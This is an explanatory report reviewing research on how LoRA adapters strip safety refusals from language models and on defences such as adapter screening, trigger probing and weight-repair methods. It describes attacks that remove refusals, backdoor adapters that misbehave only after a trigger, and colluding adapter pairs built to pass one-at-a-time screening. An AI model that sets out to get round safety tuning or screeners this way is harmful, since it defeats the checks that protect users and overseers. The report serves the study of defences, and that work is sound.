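A phone that compresses W by rounding it computes with the rounded matrix plus the adapter, so a test of the unrounded model covers neither the rounding nor the adapter. Rounding also means that adding a correction to the weights can give a different result from running it alongside them. Suppose a weight can only be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 and is currently 0.5. If software adds 0.3 and rounds to the nearest permitted value, the weight returns to 0.5 and the correction is lost. Running the adapter alongside the weights at higher precision preserves the correction.

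### When two updates add

If software loads two adapters onto the same matrix, their corrections add:

W′ = W + (α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + (α₂/r₂)B₂A₂

The adapter in the worked example can be split into two that each supply half of the correction, [[0, 0], [−0.5, −1.5]]. With only one loaded, the input (1, 1) gives (3, 2). The warning signal is still above 1, so the model refuses, and a tester who checked each adapter alone would pass both. With both loaded, the output is (3, 0) and the model no longer refuses. An attacker could split a change this way on purpose.

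Simple addition holds only within one matrix. Suppose one adapter adds U₁ to a first layer and another adds U₂ to the second. Leaving out the nonlinear steps, the two layers together compute

(W₂ + U₂)(W₁ + U₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂U₁ + U₂W₁ + U₂U₁

The last term, U₂U₁, appears only when both adapters are present, so knowing exactly what each does alone does not reveal it. Nonlinear steps create further interactions. Interactions can also be harmless or helpful, since one adapter may cancel part of another's effect.

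Rounding can also hide the effect of a pair of adapters until both are loaded. With the four permitted values above, adding a correction of 0.3 to a weight of 0.5 gives 0.8, which rounds back to 0.5. If two such corrections are added before rounding, the weight becomes 1.1, which rounds to 1.5. These combined effects cannot occur on a system that loads only one adapter at a time and removes the old one completely.

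### Willingness and knowledge

An adapter can remove a model's refusals more easily than it can add knowledge the model lacks. Untuned Llama-2 7B complied with most harmful requests, so its ability to respond came from pre-training. Removing the refusals may require changing only a few directions or the first few words of a response, while teaching a model a technical subject requires adding many separate facts and the skill to combine them.

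Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' results fit this distinction. When they trained a rank-16 adapter for a 3-billion-weight Llama model on data that included unsafe examples, the model's attack success rate rose from 2.69% to 60.58%. That rate should be read with some caution, because the team counted any reply without a common refusal phrase as a success, whether or not it was useful. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, which they used as a proxy for general knowledge, moved only from 72.01% to 73.38%. This shows that the model kept its general knowledge, but it doesn't measure how accurate the harmful answers were.

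How much an adapter can teach a model depends on its rank. Even a small adapter can teach a narrow skill or a limited set of facts, but Hu and colleagues doubted that a low-rank one could match full retraining for a language absent from the base model's training. As the rank rises, an adapter that covers all the weight matrices approaches the flexibility of full retraining.

Adapters can also draw out knowledge that the base model has but rarely uses, as the amplification in GPT-3 suggests. If a base model performs badly on a dangerous subject, a tester cannot be sure whether it lacks the knowledge or the knowledge is just hard to elicit. An app developer can partly make up for missing knowledge without an adapter by placing documents in the prompt or connecting the model to a database.

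## Experiments in which an adapter removes a model's refusals

Since 2023, researchers have tested how adapters affect refusals by training an adapter and counting how many harmful requests the model declines with and without it. Adapters trained even partly on harmful answers have cut refusals from nearly every request to a few in a hundred. Adapters trained on harmless data have had effects ranging from seriously weakening safety to slightly improving it, partly because researchers measured safety in different ways.

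### Deliberate removal in a safety-tuned model

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) ran an early experiment on Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had extensively tuned for safety. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they trained adapters for the model's three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) on synthetic harmful instructions and answers. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the data.

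The team first tested the models on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, using software to spot common refusal phrases in the replies. The original models declined almost every instruction. With its adapter loaded, the 70-billion-weight model declined 5, or about 1%. The team thought AdvBench had significant limitations, so it wrote a second test, RefusalBench, with 783 requests in seven categories of misuse. The original 70-billion-weight model declined 744 of these (95%), and the adapted one declined 5 (0.6%). A person also read the adapted model's replies to catch refusals the software had missed.

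RefusalBench has an eighth category, copyright, which the training data did not cover. Adding its 103 requests raised the adapted model's overall refusal rate only to 1.9%, so the model refused about a dozen of them. The adapter had evidently weakened refusals beyond the subjects in its training data.

The adapted model kept its other abilities. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under a simple jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round refusals, the original models still declined 35% to 55% of the AdvBench instructions, while the adapted 7- and 70-billion-weight models declined none.

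Lermen and colleagues withheld their data, their adapters and the exact method. They compared adapters to software plugins, because people can download one and add it to a model they already have. *Badllama 3* (2024) made the same point with a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Its experiments removed the model's safety tuning within minutes on a single graphics processor. The result fits in an adapter of less than 100 megabytes, smaller than those outside developers made for Apple's model, and anyone can add it to their own copy of Llama 3 8B.

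One skilled person can therefore do the training for everyone else. A device owner who downloads the finished file doesn't need harmful data, a powerful computer or any knowledge of training. The file must match the base model, so an adapter made for Llama would not work on Apple's model.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost (2024)* compared LoRA adapters with full retraining in two LLaVA models, which accept images as well as text and have 7 and 13 billion weights. After training on the same data, which included some unsafe examples, the versions with adapters had consistently higher attack success rates than the fully retrained ones, even though an adapter changes far fewer weights. The gap closed when the researchers removed the unsafe examples. They suggest that LoRA learns more from a small amount of data, and so picks up a few bad examples more readily.

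### Training with no harmful aim

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety (2023)* raised the possibility that a developer could weaken safety tuning by accident. In its experiments, fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also made models less safe, though less so than fine-tuning on harmful data. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, and the datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. The experiments concerned fine-tuning in general, not adapters specifically.

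Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained adapters for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They used the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, with safety-related questions removed. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. A separate language model, trained on human judgements, decided whether each reply gave substantial help. In every case, the adapted model complied with substantially more requests than the original.

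To find the cause, the team kept the questions in both datasets but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these did much less damage to safety, which even improved for a while with the Dolly questions. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from the content or format of new training data, and less from the mechanics of training an adapter. This is a problem for developers, because they usually train an adapter to get answers that the base model doesn't already give.

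The study is weaker evidence about built-in models because it may not have started from safety-tuned ones. It describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, a stage that usually includes safety tuning, but it links to the versions without that training. Some of the increase may therefore come from a text predictor learning to answer questions rather than a safety-tuned model losing its refusals.

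In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that also reruns many published attacks on small models, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for instruction-tuned models on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The models still refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. The refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct rose from 82% to 95%, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B Instruct fell from 100% to 99%.

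But when 5% of the training examples were harmful, the Llama model declined only 4% of the requests and the Qwen model only 6%. A developer who trains on scraped web pages or customer conversations could easily include harmful answers without knowing it.

### Small changes on everyday tasks

Three members of Fraser's team later took part in a broader experiment, reported in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The team trained adapters for four instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Four of their datasets had answers that software could check, so they could pick the adapter that performed best on its task, as a developer probably would. They then sent each model 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the replies.

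The table gives the attack success rate before and after training on each task.

| Training task | Llama 1B (9.4% before) | Llama 8B (5.1% before) | Qwen 4B (27.0% before) | Qwen 8B (6.8% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science problems with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

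The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in 5. The two large increases, for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science, are misleading. Training had taught these models to answer with a single letter, and they tended to answer harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard classed many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter provides no harmful information. Eight of the other nine increases were smaller than 3 percentage points.

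These figures are much milder than Fraser's, and they suggest that an adapter for a narrow, harmless task often leaves most of a model's safety tuning in place. However, the smallest Llama model's attack success rate nearly doubled after training on yes-or-no questions, which have no obvious connection with safety.

The two studies also found different effects from longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance stayed high or kept rising. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse at first and then recovered, though they don't yet know why.

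### Domain adapters that never learned to refuse

Some developers train adapters to specialize a model in a field such as medicine or law. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained 80 such adapters, ten for each of eight fields, and combined them with seven models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The combined models had an average attack success rate of 69.8%. When the team mixed safety examples into the training data, the rate was 1.4%.

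The seven models had only been through pre-training and had no refusals to lose, so this experiment is not evidence that domain adapters remove refusals. The team chose such models so that the adapter alone would determine how safe the combination was. The experiment does show that an adapter trained only on expert answers does not supply refusals that the base model lacks.

Arazzi and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 54.14%, averaged over the eight fields, for domain adapters on an instruction-tuned model, which should have had safety tuning. We can't tell how much of that rate the adapters caused, because the study compares repaired adapters with unrepaired ones and gives no result for the same model without an adapter.

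The team then downloaded 14 adapters from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. With one made to correct errors in scanned text, a model gave harmful replies to 80% of test requests. The rate was also 80% with an adapter published to remove refusals. Here too, the model an adapter runs on matters more than the adapter's purpose. The team ran the text-correction adapter on the pre-trained model it was made for, which didn't refuse requests even without the adapter. The refusal-removing adapter was made for an instruction-tuned model, but the team ran it on a different model, which may have weakened its effect.

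### Why an honest developer can cause the same failure

If every training example contains a helpful answer, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse, so refusals can weaken even when the data includes nothing harmful. Because refusals depend on few directions in the model's internal state, a small change to the model can be enough to weaken them.

A developer's usual tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. A developer building a recipe app will check whether the recipes are good, and an adapter can pass that test even if it has weakened the model's refusals. Reading the training data may not help either. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless examples written as lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to weaken refusals the most. They think most well-intentioned developers don't know they are releasing a less safe model.

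Li and colleagues also tested a deliberate attack that used only harmless questions and answers. On 50 requests, it cut the 3-billion-weight Llama model's refusal rate from 74% to 6% and the 4-billion-weight Qwen model's from 100% to 22%. A company therefore can't rule out an attack by screening training data for harmful text. The attack changed all the models' weights, so it doesn't prove that an adapter could do the same.

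An honest developer and an attacker can therefore end up with similar files. Both adapters have the right format and do their advertised job, and both developers can sign them with valid keys. But the attacker is much more likely to remove refusals. An attacker who trains on harmful answers can expect to remove nearly all of them, while an honest developer who starts from a safety-tuned model and uses clean data may well remove very few.

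Mixing safety examples into the training data, as Apple does for its own features, reduces the risk. The developer has to know this is necessary and then test the result.

### Adding a harmful adapter to a useful one

In an attack called LoRATK, the attacker trains only a harmful adapter and merges it with a useful one that somebody else has published. The two change different parts of the model, so they interfere little and the merged adapter needs no further training. The user receives what looks like an ordinary adapter for the advertised task.

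Li and colleagues ran this attack on Qwen3 4B Instruct. The model declined 98% to 99% of 99 harmful requests before the merger and 9% to 10% afterwards. Its accuracy on a test of yes-or-no reading questions fell only from 73.4% to between 72.4% and 72.5%, so a user who checked only the advertised skill would hardly notice a difference.

Allowing only one adapter at a time would not stop this, because the adapters are merged before the file reaches the device. An app developer could also unknowingly pass on the problem by merging a downloaded adapter into their own.

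In LoRATK, a trigger in the user's request activates the harmful behaviour, and the reported refusal rates do not separate requests with a trigger from those without one. The fall to 9% or 10% may therefore not apply to every harmful request.

In another of the survey's experiments, Li and colleagues trained adapters to answer harmful requests only when a particular kind of passage came first. With the passage, the 3-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model answered 82% of 50 harmful requests and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen Instruct model answered 56%. Without it, neither model answered any, so testing the adapters on these requests alone would not have revealed the problem.

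Adapters were less successful at a more complicated task. When Li and colleagues reran an attack on models that operate a computer, they could not use adapters to plant a hidden behaviour effectively in models of 1 to 4 billion weights, and had to retrain all the weights instead. Model size may be the reason, since the original study used adapters on models of 6 to 13 billion weights. For small built-in models, removing refusals may be considerably easier than teaching a hidden sequence of actions.

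### A low refusal rate needs a baseline

The survey also ran LoRATK on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which declined only 0% to 2% of the requests before the merger and 4% to 5% of the same requests after it. The test therefore detected no loss of refusals, even though the reported attack success rate was about 95%, higher than on Qwen.

The table compares refusal rates before and after adding an adapter in several of these experiments. The first row is from Lermen and colleagues, and the others are from Li and colleagues.

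| Base model | Adapter | Test requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Trained on harmful answers | 783 | 95% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Trained on harmless examples | 100 | 82% | 95% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Trained on harmless examples | 100 | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Trained on data with 5% harmful examples | 100 | 82% | 4% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Trained on data with 5% harmful examples | 100 | 100% | 6% |
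| Qwen3 4B Instruct | LoRATK merger | 99 | 98–99% | 9–10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | LoRATK merger | 99 | 0–2% | 4–5% |

The Llama 3.2 model's baseline refusal rate was 82% in one test, 74% in another and almost zero in the LoRATK test. Li and colleagues attribute the last result to the lack of a strong safety baseline, but the model refused many harmful requests in the other two tests. The LoRATK requests may have been better at getting around its refusals. The useful adapter may also have been loaded already when the team measured the baseline, and may have weakened the refusals. The survey specifies only that the measurement came before the merger.

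In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained adapters on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples and measured the share of harmful outputs. It was 89.0% for the 3-billion-weight Llama Instruct model, 90.0% for the 4-billion-weight Qwen Instruct model and 88.5% for a 1-billion-weight Llama model that had never had safety tuning. These figures are so similar that, without a baseline, readers couldn't tell which models had lost their safety tuning and which had never had any.

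### The evaluator and the test set change the answer

Counting refusal phrases takes little compute and is easy to repeat, and Li and colleagues used it for most of the refusal rates above. It misses refusals phrased in unusual words and counts nonsense replies as successful attacks. A classifier such as Llama Guard classifies replies by their content, but it also makes mistakes, as the single-letter answers showed.

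Arazzi and colleagues scored the same replies with three evaluators. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model with domain adapters, Llama Guard gave an attack success rate of 66.9%, a classifier called SecureBreak gave 60.6%, and a search for refusal phrases gave 90.4%. But the phrase search gave the lowest rate for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with adapters trained on safety data, at 0.8%, compared with 19.1% from Llama Guard and 1.4% from SecureBreak.

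Part of the disagreement is about what counts as safe. A model can answer a harmful request without giving dangerous help, for example by explaining the risks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models usually complied more often than Llama Guard classified their replies as harmful. When the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, compliance often rose while harmful replies became rarer. Training could therefore appear to make the model safer or less safe, depending on which measure a researcher used.

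The choice of test requests affects the measured safety too. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of 500 clearly harmful requests.

Chance also affects how often a model complies with harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues trained the same adapter five times and changed only the random seed, the number that sets the order of random choices during training. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. More randomness in word choice when generating replies made the Llama models comply more often on average, but made no clear difference to the Mistral models.

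A difference of a few percentage points between two single training runs is therefore weak evidence. This affects most of the results for harmless adapters, where the changes are small, but hardly affects those for harmful adapters, because a different seed or evaluator is unlikely to explain a fall from nearly 100% to below 10%.

Even a reliable count of refusals doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of replies to requests for hate speech. Training on Dolly made the Mistral model's replies more toxic on average and produced some extremely toxic ones, while the Llama model's average changed little. In one example, the Llama model technically complied, but the text it wrote was essentially harmless.

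### Built-in models on phones and laptops

None of these experiments used Apple's on-device model, Google's Gemini Nano or Microsoft's Phi Silica, so they give no refusal rates for these built-in models, with or without an adapter. Nearly all used open-weight models, mostly on graphics processors of the kind found in data centres. The main exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that runs on OpenAI's servers.

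These experiments are still relevant because some of the tested models are close in size to Apple's. The adapters in the LoRATK experiment had rank 16, half the rank of those from Apple's toolkit, so a developer's adapter probably had enough capacity to weaken refusals in version 26. It would be surprising if Apple's model were immune, unless its safety tuning differs from that of the open models in some important way.

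The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Even among small open models, Llama and Qwen often responded differently to the same attack. Fraser and colleagues also cite 2024 research suggesting that 2-bit compression, which Apple uses, makes models more vulnerable than 4- or 8-bit compression does. However, the effect of Apple's recovery adapter on refusals is unknown.

Apple's guardrails also complicate the measurement, because a test through an ordinary app would measure the built-in model and the filters together. A useful test would send the same harmful requests to the model with and without the adapter, and would record the model's refusals separately from the filters' blocks.

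## Experiments on screening adapters and on base models that resist them

A platform that accepts other people's adapters can screen out unsafe files or repair them so that the model still refuses harmful requests. It can also use a base model that keeps refusing such requests whichever adapter is loaded. Researchers have tested all three defences on open-weight models. Most worked well against the attacks they were designed to stop, but less well against others.

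The most obvious way to screen an adapter is to load it and send the model a set of harmful requests. This would catch the adapters that reduce the refusal rate from nearly 100% to a few percent. It would miss an adapter that misbehaves only after a trigger the tester doesn't know, and it requires generating hundreds of answers for each adapter. Some researchers have therefore examined the file itself for signs that the adapter is harmful.

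### Signs in the weights

Paul built his 38 adapters for a small Llama model mainly to test this idea. Ten were healthy adapters, trained on answers that human raters had preferred. Another fourteen were trained on reversed ratings, eight to prefer the more harmful answer in each pair and six to prefer the less helpful one. Paul measured how large each adapter's corrections were, how they spread over different directions, and how closely those directions matched the ones in healthy adapters. A simple classifier was trained on 23 adapters to tell healthy ones from altered ones, and it then classified another 11 correctly.

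Eleven adapters are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The test set held at most five of any one kind, and a screener that wrongly flags one healthy adapter in five would still pass five healthy ones in a row about a third of the time. Paul made the healthy adapters by supervised fine-tuning and the altered ones by other methods, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the method instead of the harm. A second comparison avoids this problem because its two groups, both trained on reversed ratings, used the same method and settings and differed only in their data. The classifier also told these groups apart perfectly, but on only five test adapters.

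Paul then sent the models 330 harmful requests. The attack success rate averaged 26.6% for the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, 15.3% for those trained to prefer unhelpful ones and 11.2% for the healthy adapters. The classifier scored both altered groups as almost certainly abnormal, so a platform that relied on its score would have rejected the unhelpful adapters too, although they were only slightly more harmful than the healthy ones.

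The classifier failed completely on the adapters that Paul calculated directly from the model's internal state, ranking every one as healthier than every adapter trained on reversed ratings. The calculated adapters produced repetitive nonsense, so they may not resemble harmful adapters that work. Still, a screener can evidently misjudge, with high confidence, adapters made by a method it wasn't trained on, and the attacker chooses the method. Paul suggests a separate classifier for each known method, with a general anomaly test as a fallback.

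Attackers can also design adapters to avoid detection. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, tested whether existing screeners could detect a new kind of adapter with a hidden trigger. PEFTGuard, which examines the weights, classified every adapter as clean, including all the poisoned ones. LLMScan, which monitors the model's internal computation as it runs, caught 72% and 89% of the poisoned versions of two adapters, but only 22% and 25% for two others. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of clean adapters.

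False alarms matter more on a large platform. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 adapters, 10 of which are harmful, and its screener catches nine of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Reviewers would then have to check about 500 harmless files along with the nine harmful ones.

### Probing for a hidden trigger

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared inspecting an adapter's weights with probing its behaviour. His adapters turned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights into a security filter that labelled each prompt as harmless or as an injection (text meant to slip unauthorised instructions to a model). The poisoned versions labelled injections as harmless whenever a reference to a particular internet standard came first. Their accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%, so a user who tested only those prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

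Lelle's behavioural detector puts short phrases in front of test prompts and records how the labels change. It looks for one phrase with a much stronger effect than the others, and for a high rate of changed labels across all the phrases. He calibrated it on 34 adapters. The detector separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when the phrases included wording close to the trigger, and otherwise caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

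Choosing the phrases is difficult because a poisoned adapter may react to something unexpected. The Qwen adapter let through 96% of injections after a reference to any standard in the same series, but only 17% after similar references to other organisations' standards, so one sample citation cannot represent all citations. In a Llama model trained with the same trigger, the adapter reacted to the first word of the phrase, a common English word, and not to the standard. With a second trigger, made of ordinary words, the search for one unusually powerful phrase failed entirely.

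No single measure of the weights worked on every model. The sizes of the corrections varied more across the parts of the model in poisoned adapters, and this unevenness alone separated them perfectly from clean adapters on the 1.5-billion-weight model. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the same measure scored 0.65 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork), and no similar measure scored above 0.70. It scored 0.56 on the Llama model, where the average size of the corrections separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly, though Lelle had only six adapters to compare. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. The behavioural detector's thresholds worked on the other two models without adjustment.

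These calibration problems would be smaller for a phone maker than for a public website. Adapters from Apple's toolkit all had rank 32 and fitted one version of one model, so Apple could have calibrated a weight-based screener for that case, but would have had to recalibrate it with each model update. Lelle's detection rates would not apply directly, because his adapters changed a filter's labels and he did not measure refusals.

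Screening constrains an app developer or outside attacker only if they have to submit their adapter to a platform. A device owner can avoid screening by loading a file directly.

### Two adapters that fail only together

All these screeners check one file at a time. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed how a pair of adapters can pass such a check and still remove a model's refusals. One adapter rewrote text in the style of Shakespeare and the other solved mathematics problems. Loaded alone, each did its job and left the model's refusals in place. With both loaded, the model answered most harmful requests, even without a trigger or special wording.

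Ding trained such pairs for three instruction-tuned models. The adapters had rank 32, as in Apple's toolkit, and each amounted to less than 0.5% of the model's weights. For each case, the table gives the attack success rate first on AdvBench, as judged by Llama Guard, and then on HarmBench, a harder set of harmful requests, as judged by its own classifier.

| Adapters loaded | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Llama 3, 8B |
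|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% / 3.1% | 0% / 11.5% | 0% / 5.6% |
| Style only | 0% / 4.6% | 0% / 10.5% | 0% / 0.9% |
| Mathematics only | 0% / 1.5% | 0% / 4.0% | 0% / 1.6% |
| Both | 98.2% / 47.8% | 100% / 68.6% | 98.2% / 60.5% |

The AdvBench figures probably overstate the attack's success, because the adapters were trained on other requests from the same list. The HarmBench figures are a better guide to unfamiliar requests, and there the success rate still rose from a few per cent to about half or more. The results also depend on the evaluator. Llama Guard gave the pairs a HarmBench success rate of 90% to 95%, but it also gave the models without any adapter a rate of 25% to 32%.

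The colluding pairs barely changed the results of ordinary tests. The Llama model scored 67.8% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, without adapters and 67.4% with both. The models rarely refused harmless requests in any configuration. PEFTGuard classified both Llama adapters as clean, though its training data included no examples of collusion. Ding also tried a score from Safe LoRA, a 2024 repair method that compares an adapter with the changes made by safety tuning. The colluding adapters mostly scored between a harmless adapter and a harmful one, too close to both to be classified reliably.

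Loading two adapters does not by itself remove a model's refusals. Ding combined each half of the Llama pair with an unrelated coding adapter. The HarmBench attack success rate was 16.4% for one combination and 4.3% for the other, compared with 60.5% for the matching pair. The coding adapter alone raised the rate from 5.6% to 16.0%, although Ding had trained it with no harmful aim.

An attacker can also split the change among more files. With three adapters, the attack success rate fell to an average of 0.6% for each file alone but rose to 65.4% for the full set. A fourth adapter helped very little more. Each extra file makes an unsuspecting user less likely to assemble the whole set, so Ding considers two or three the practical choice. The attacker might publish them as a matching collection and recommend using them together. A dishonest app developer could have the app load them without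 persuading anyone.

### Counting combinations

A platform with n adapters can test each one alone in n tests. The number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

because each of the n adapters can go with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice. A hundred adapters make 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 make almost 50 million. Groups of three are more numerous still: a hundred adapters make 161,700 of them. If every test uses several hundred harmful requests, a large public collection soon becomes impossible to check in full.

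Loading only one adapter at a time removes the problem, as long as the system unloads each adapter completely and never merges one into the base weights. The n individual tests then cover every state the model can reach. Somebody could still merge a colluding pair into one file beforehand, but that file would carry the whole effect, so testing it alone would show that the refusals were gone.

The maker's own adapters complicate the rule slightly. In version 26, a developer's adapter may have run on top of Apple's recovery adapter, which offsets the effects of compression. The recovery adapter is the same for everybody, so this doesn't create many pairs. The tester only has to keep it loaded during each of the n tests.

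Platforms that need to load several adapters at once can also limit the work by allowing only combinations they have tested, or by testing a combination when a user first asks for it. Ding's pairs made the models comply with most harmful requests, so testing with a few dozen such requests would be enough to reveal the change. If the combined model also needed a trigger phrase, the tester would again have to guess it.

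### Keeping an adapter's changes within safe directions

A platform may prefer to repair an adapter, particularly if it is useful and its developer weakened the refusals by accident. Several methods do this by changing the numbers in the finished file, without the developer's training data. They begin with two versions of the base model, one from before safety tuning and one from after. For each weight matrix, they calculate

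V = W(after) − W(before)

The main directions in V are the ones in which the weights moved as the model learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The methods treat these directions as safe and the rest of an adapter's correction as possibly unsafe.

The methods differ in how they treat the suspicious part. For example, a hypothetical correction might consist of two numbers, (3, 4), where the first lies in a safe direction and the second does not.

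- Safe LoRA picks out the layers where the adapter departs furthest from the safe directions and keeps only the safe part there, leaving (3, 0).
- SPLoRA deletes the adapter's whole correction in the layers with the greatest departure, leaving (0, 0), and keeps (3, 4) everywhere else.
- CSULoRA keeps the safe part and shrinks the other in proportion to how much it dominates. By its formula, (3, 4) becomes roughly (3, 1.6).

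CSULoRA multiplies each suspicious part by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the energy of that part (the sum of its squared entries) divided by a reference value. In this example, the safe part has an energy of 9 and the suspicious part has an energy of 16. The reference value is the safe energy plus 5% of the total, or 10.25, so λ is about 1.56 and the multiplier is about 0.39. The full calculation divides each correction into four parts, because it considers directions in a matrix's input as well as its output. It then compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank, so the repaired file works like any other.

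A change that strengthens the safety tuning and one that reverses it can lie along exactly the same directions, and none of the three methods uses the sign to tell them apart. Experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues point to the same difficulty, since changes along the directions that safety training had altered most could also strengthen harmful behaviour. Repair of this kind may still work on adapters whose makers didn't consider it, but may not work against an attacker who prepared for it.

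### How well repair works

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPLoRA in *Safe Pruning LoRA* and tested it on four chat models with adapters for summarising conversations. The adapters' training data included some harmful examples. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the adapter raised the attack success rate from 5.2% to 25.3%. Safe LoRA reduced it to 8.6% and SPLoRA to 6.9%. SPLoRA barely changed the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries, which was 31.0% before the repair and 30.9% after it.

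SPLoRA worked less well on a Gemma model, also with 7 billion weights. The adapter raised that model's attack success rate from 9.3% to 70.5%, and SPLoRA reduced it only to 25.6%. Pruning more layers did not always help. On the Llama 2 model, the attack success rate was lowest with 10 layers pruned. With 20 pruned, it rose to 8.6% and the summaries also got worse.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues repeated the comparison with CSULoRA included. They used the adapters described earlier, which were trained to follow detailed instructions on data that included unsafe examples. The table gives the attack success rate, measured by searching for refusal phrases, and the score on an instruction-following test.

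| Adapter | Llama 3.2 3B: attack success | Llama 3.2 3B: instructions | Gemma 3 4B: attack success | Gemma 3 4B: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Unrepaired | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SPLoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but had no useful effect on Llama. SPLoRA, which had done well in its inventors' tests, failed on both. CSULoRA restored refusals on both models, but on Llama it removed 3.8 of the 9.4 points the adapter had added to the instruction score. On Gemma, the repaired adapter scored slightly higher than the unrepaired one. These figures come from one training run per model, and the team ran the competing methods mostly with default settings.

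Arazzi and colleagues tested CSULoRA as a rival method on their domain adapters, using an instruction-tuned model. CSULoRA lowered the average attack success rate only from 54.1% to 43.6%, and SPLoRA lowered it to 46.8%. The difference from CSULoRA's earlier result is far too large to be chance. The adapters, requests and evaluators all differed, so the method may suit some kinds of adapter much better than others. Each new repair method has also come out ahead in the paper that introduced it, which is a reason to wait for independent tests.

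Arazzi and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures. They trained two versions of each domain adapter, one with safety examples and one without, and subtracted one from the other to find the change that made the adapter safe. These changes pointed in almost unrelated directions across domains, with an average similarity of 0.028 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the corrections for a medical adapter and a legal one differ that much, a single set of safe directions cannot repair both.

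### Translating an unsafe adapter into a safe one

Their alternative, NeWTral, is a neural network that takes an adapter's weights as input and outputs new ones. It is trained on the paired adapters to turn the version without safety examples into something close to the version with them. Once trained, it can process an unfamiliar adapter in one pass, without any text. The repaired adapter runs as fast as the original.

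The team found that a translator can lower the attack success rate by degrading an adapter's expertise. One of the team's networks pushed every adapter towards the same generic, cautious assistant. Attack success rates were low, but accuracy on ordinary expert questions fell by an average of 23 percentage points, and by 43 points on one Mistral model. Another network stayed close to each original adapter and left more harmful behaviour in place. NeWTral blends the two, using a third network to set the proportions from each matrix's statistics.

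Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the blend cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to about 13%. It lowered accuracy on expert questions by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for adapters trained with safety examples from the start. Measured with Llama Guard, the attack success rate fell from 66.9% to 7.2% for the smaller Llama model, but only from 60.3% to 19.1% for the largest Qwen model. Attack success was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher when the repaired adapters came from a field left out of the translator's training.

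Usefulness and safety can be hard to separate in chemistry because the expert knowledge is itself dangerous. The chemistry network gave substantive answers to harmful requests, whereas in law the more careful network often responded with irrelevant boilerplate about statutes, which was unhelpful but not a refusal. The blend raised the refusal rate in chemistry from 40% to 77%.

These seven models had no safety tuning, so the 13% figure does not cover adapters trained on an already safe model, which is the case closest to a phone's. The translator also works with only one base model and requires training dozens of paired adapters first. The main experiment used 80 pairs for each model. A phone maker could do this for its one shared model, but would have to start again with a new version of the model.

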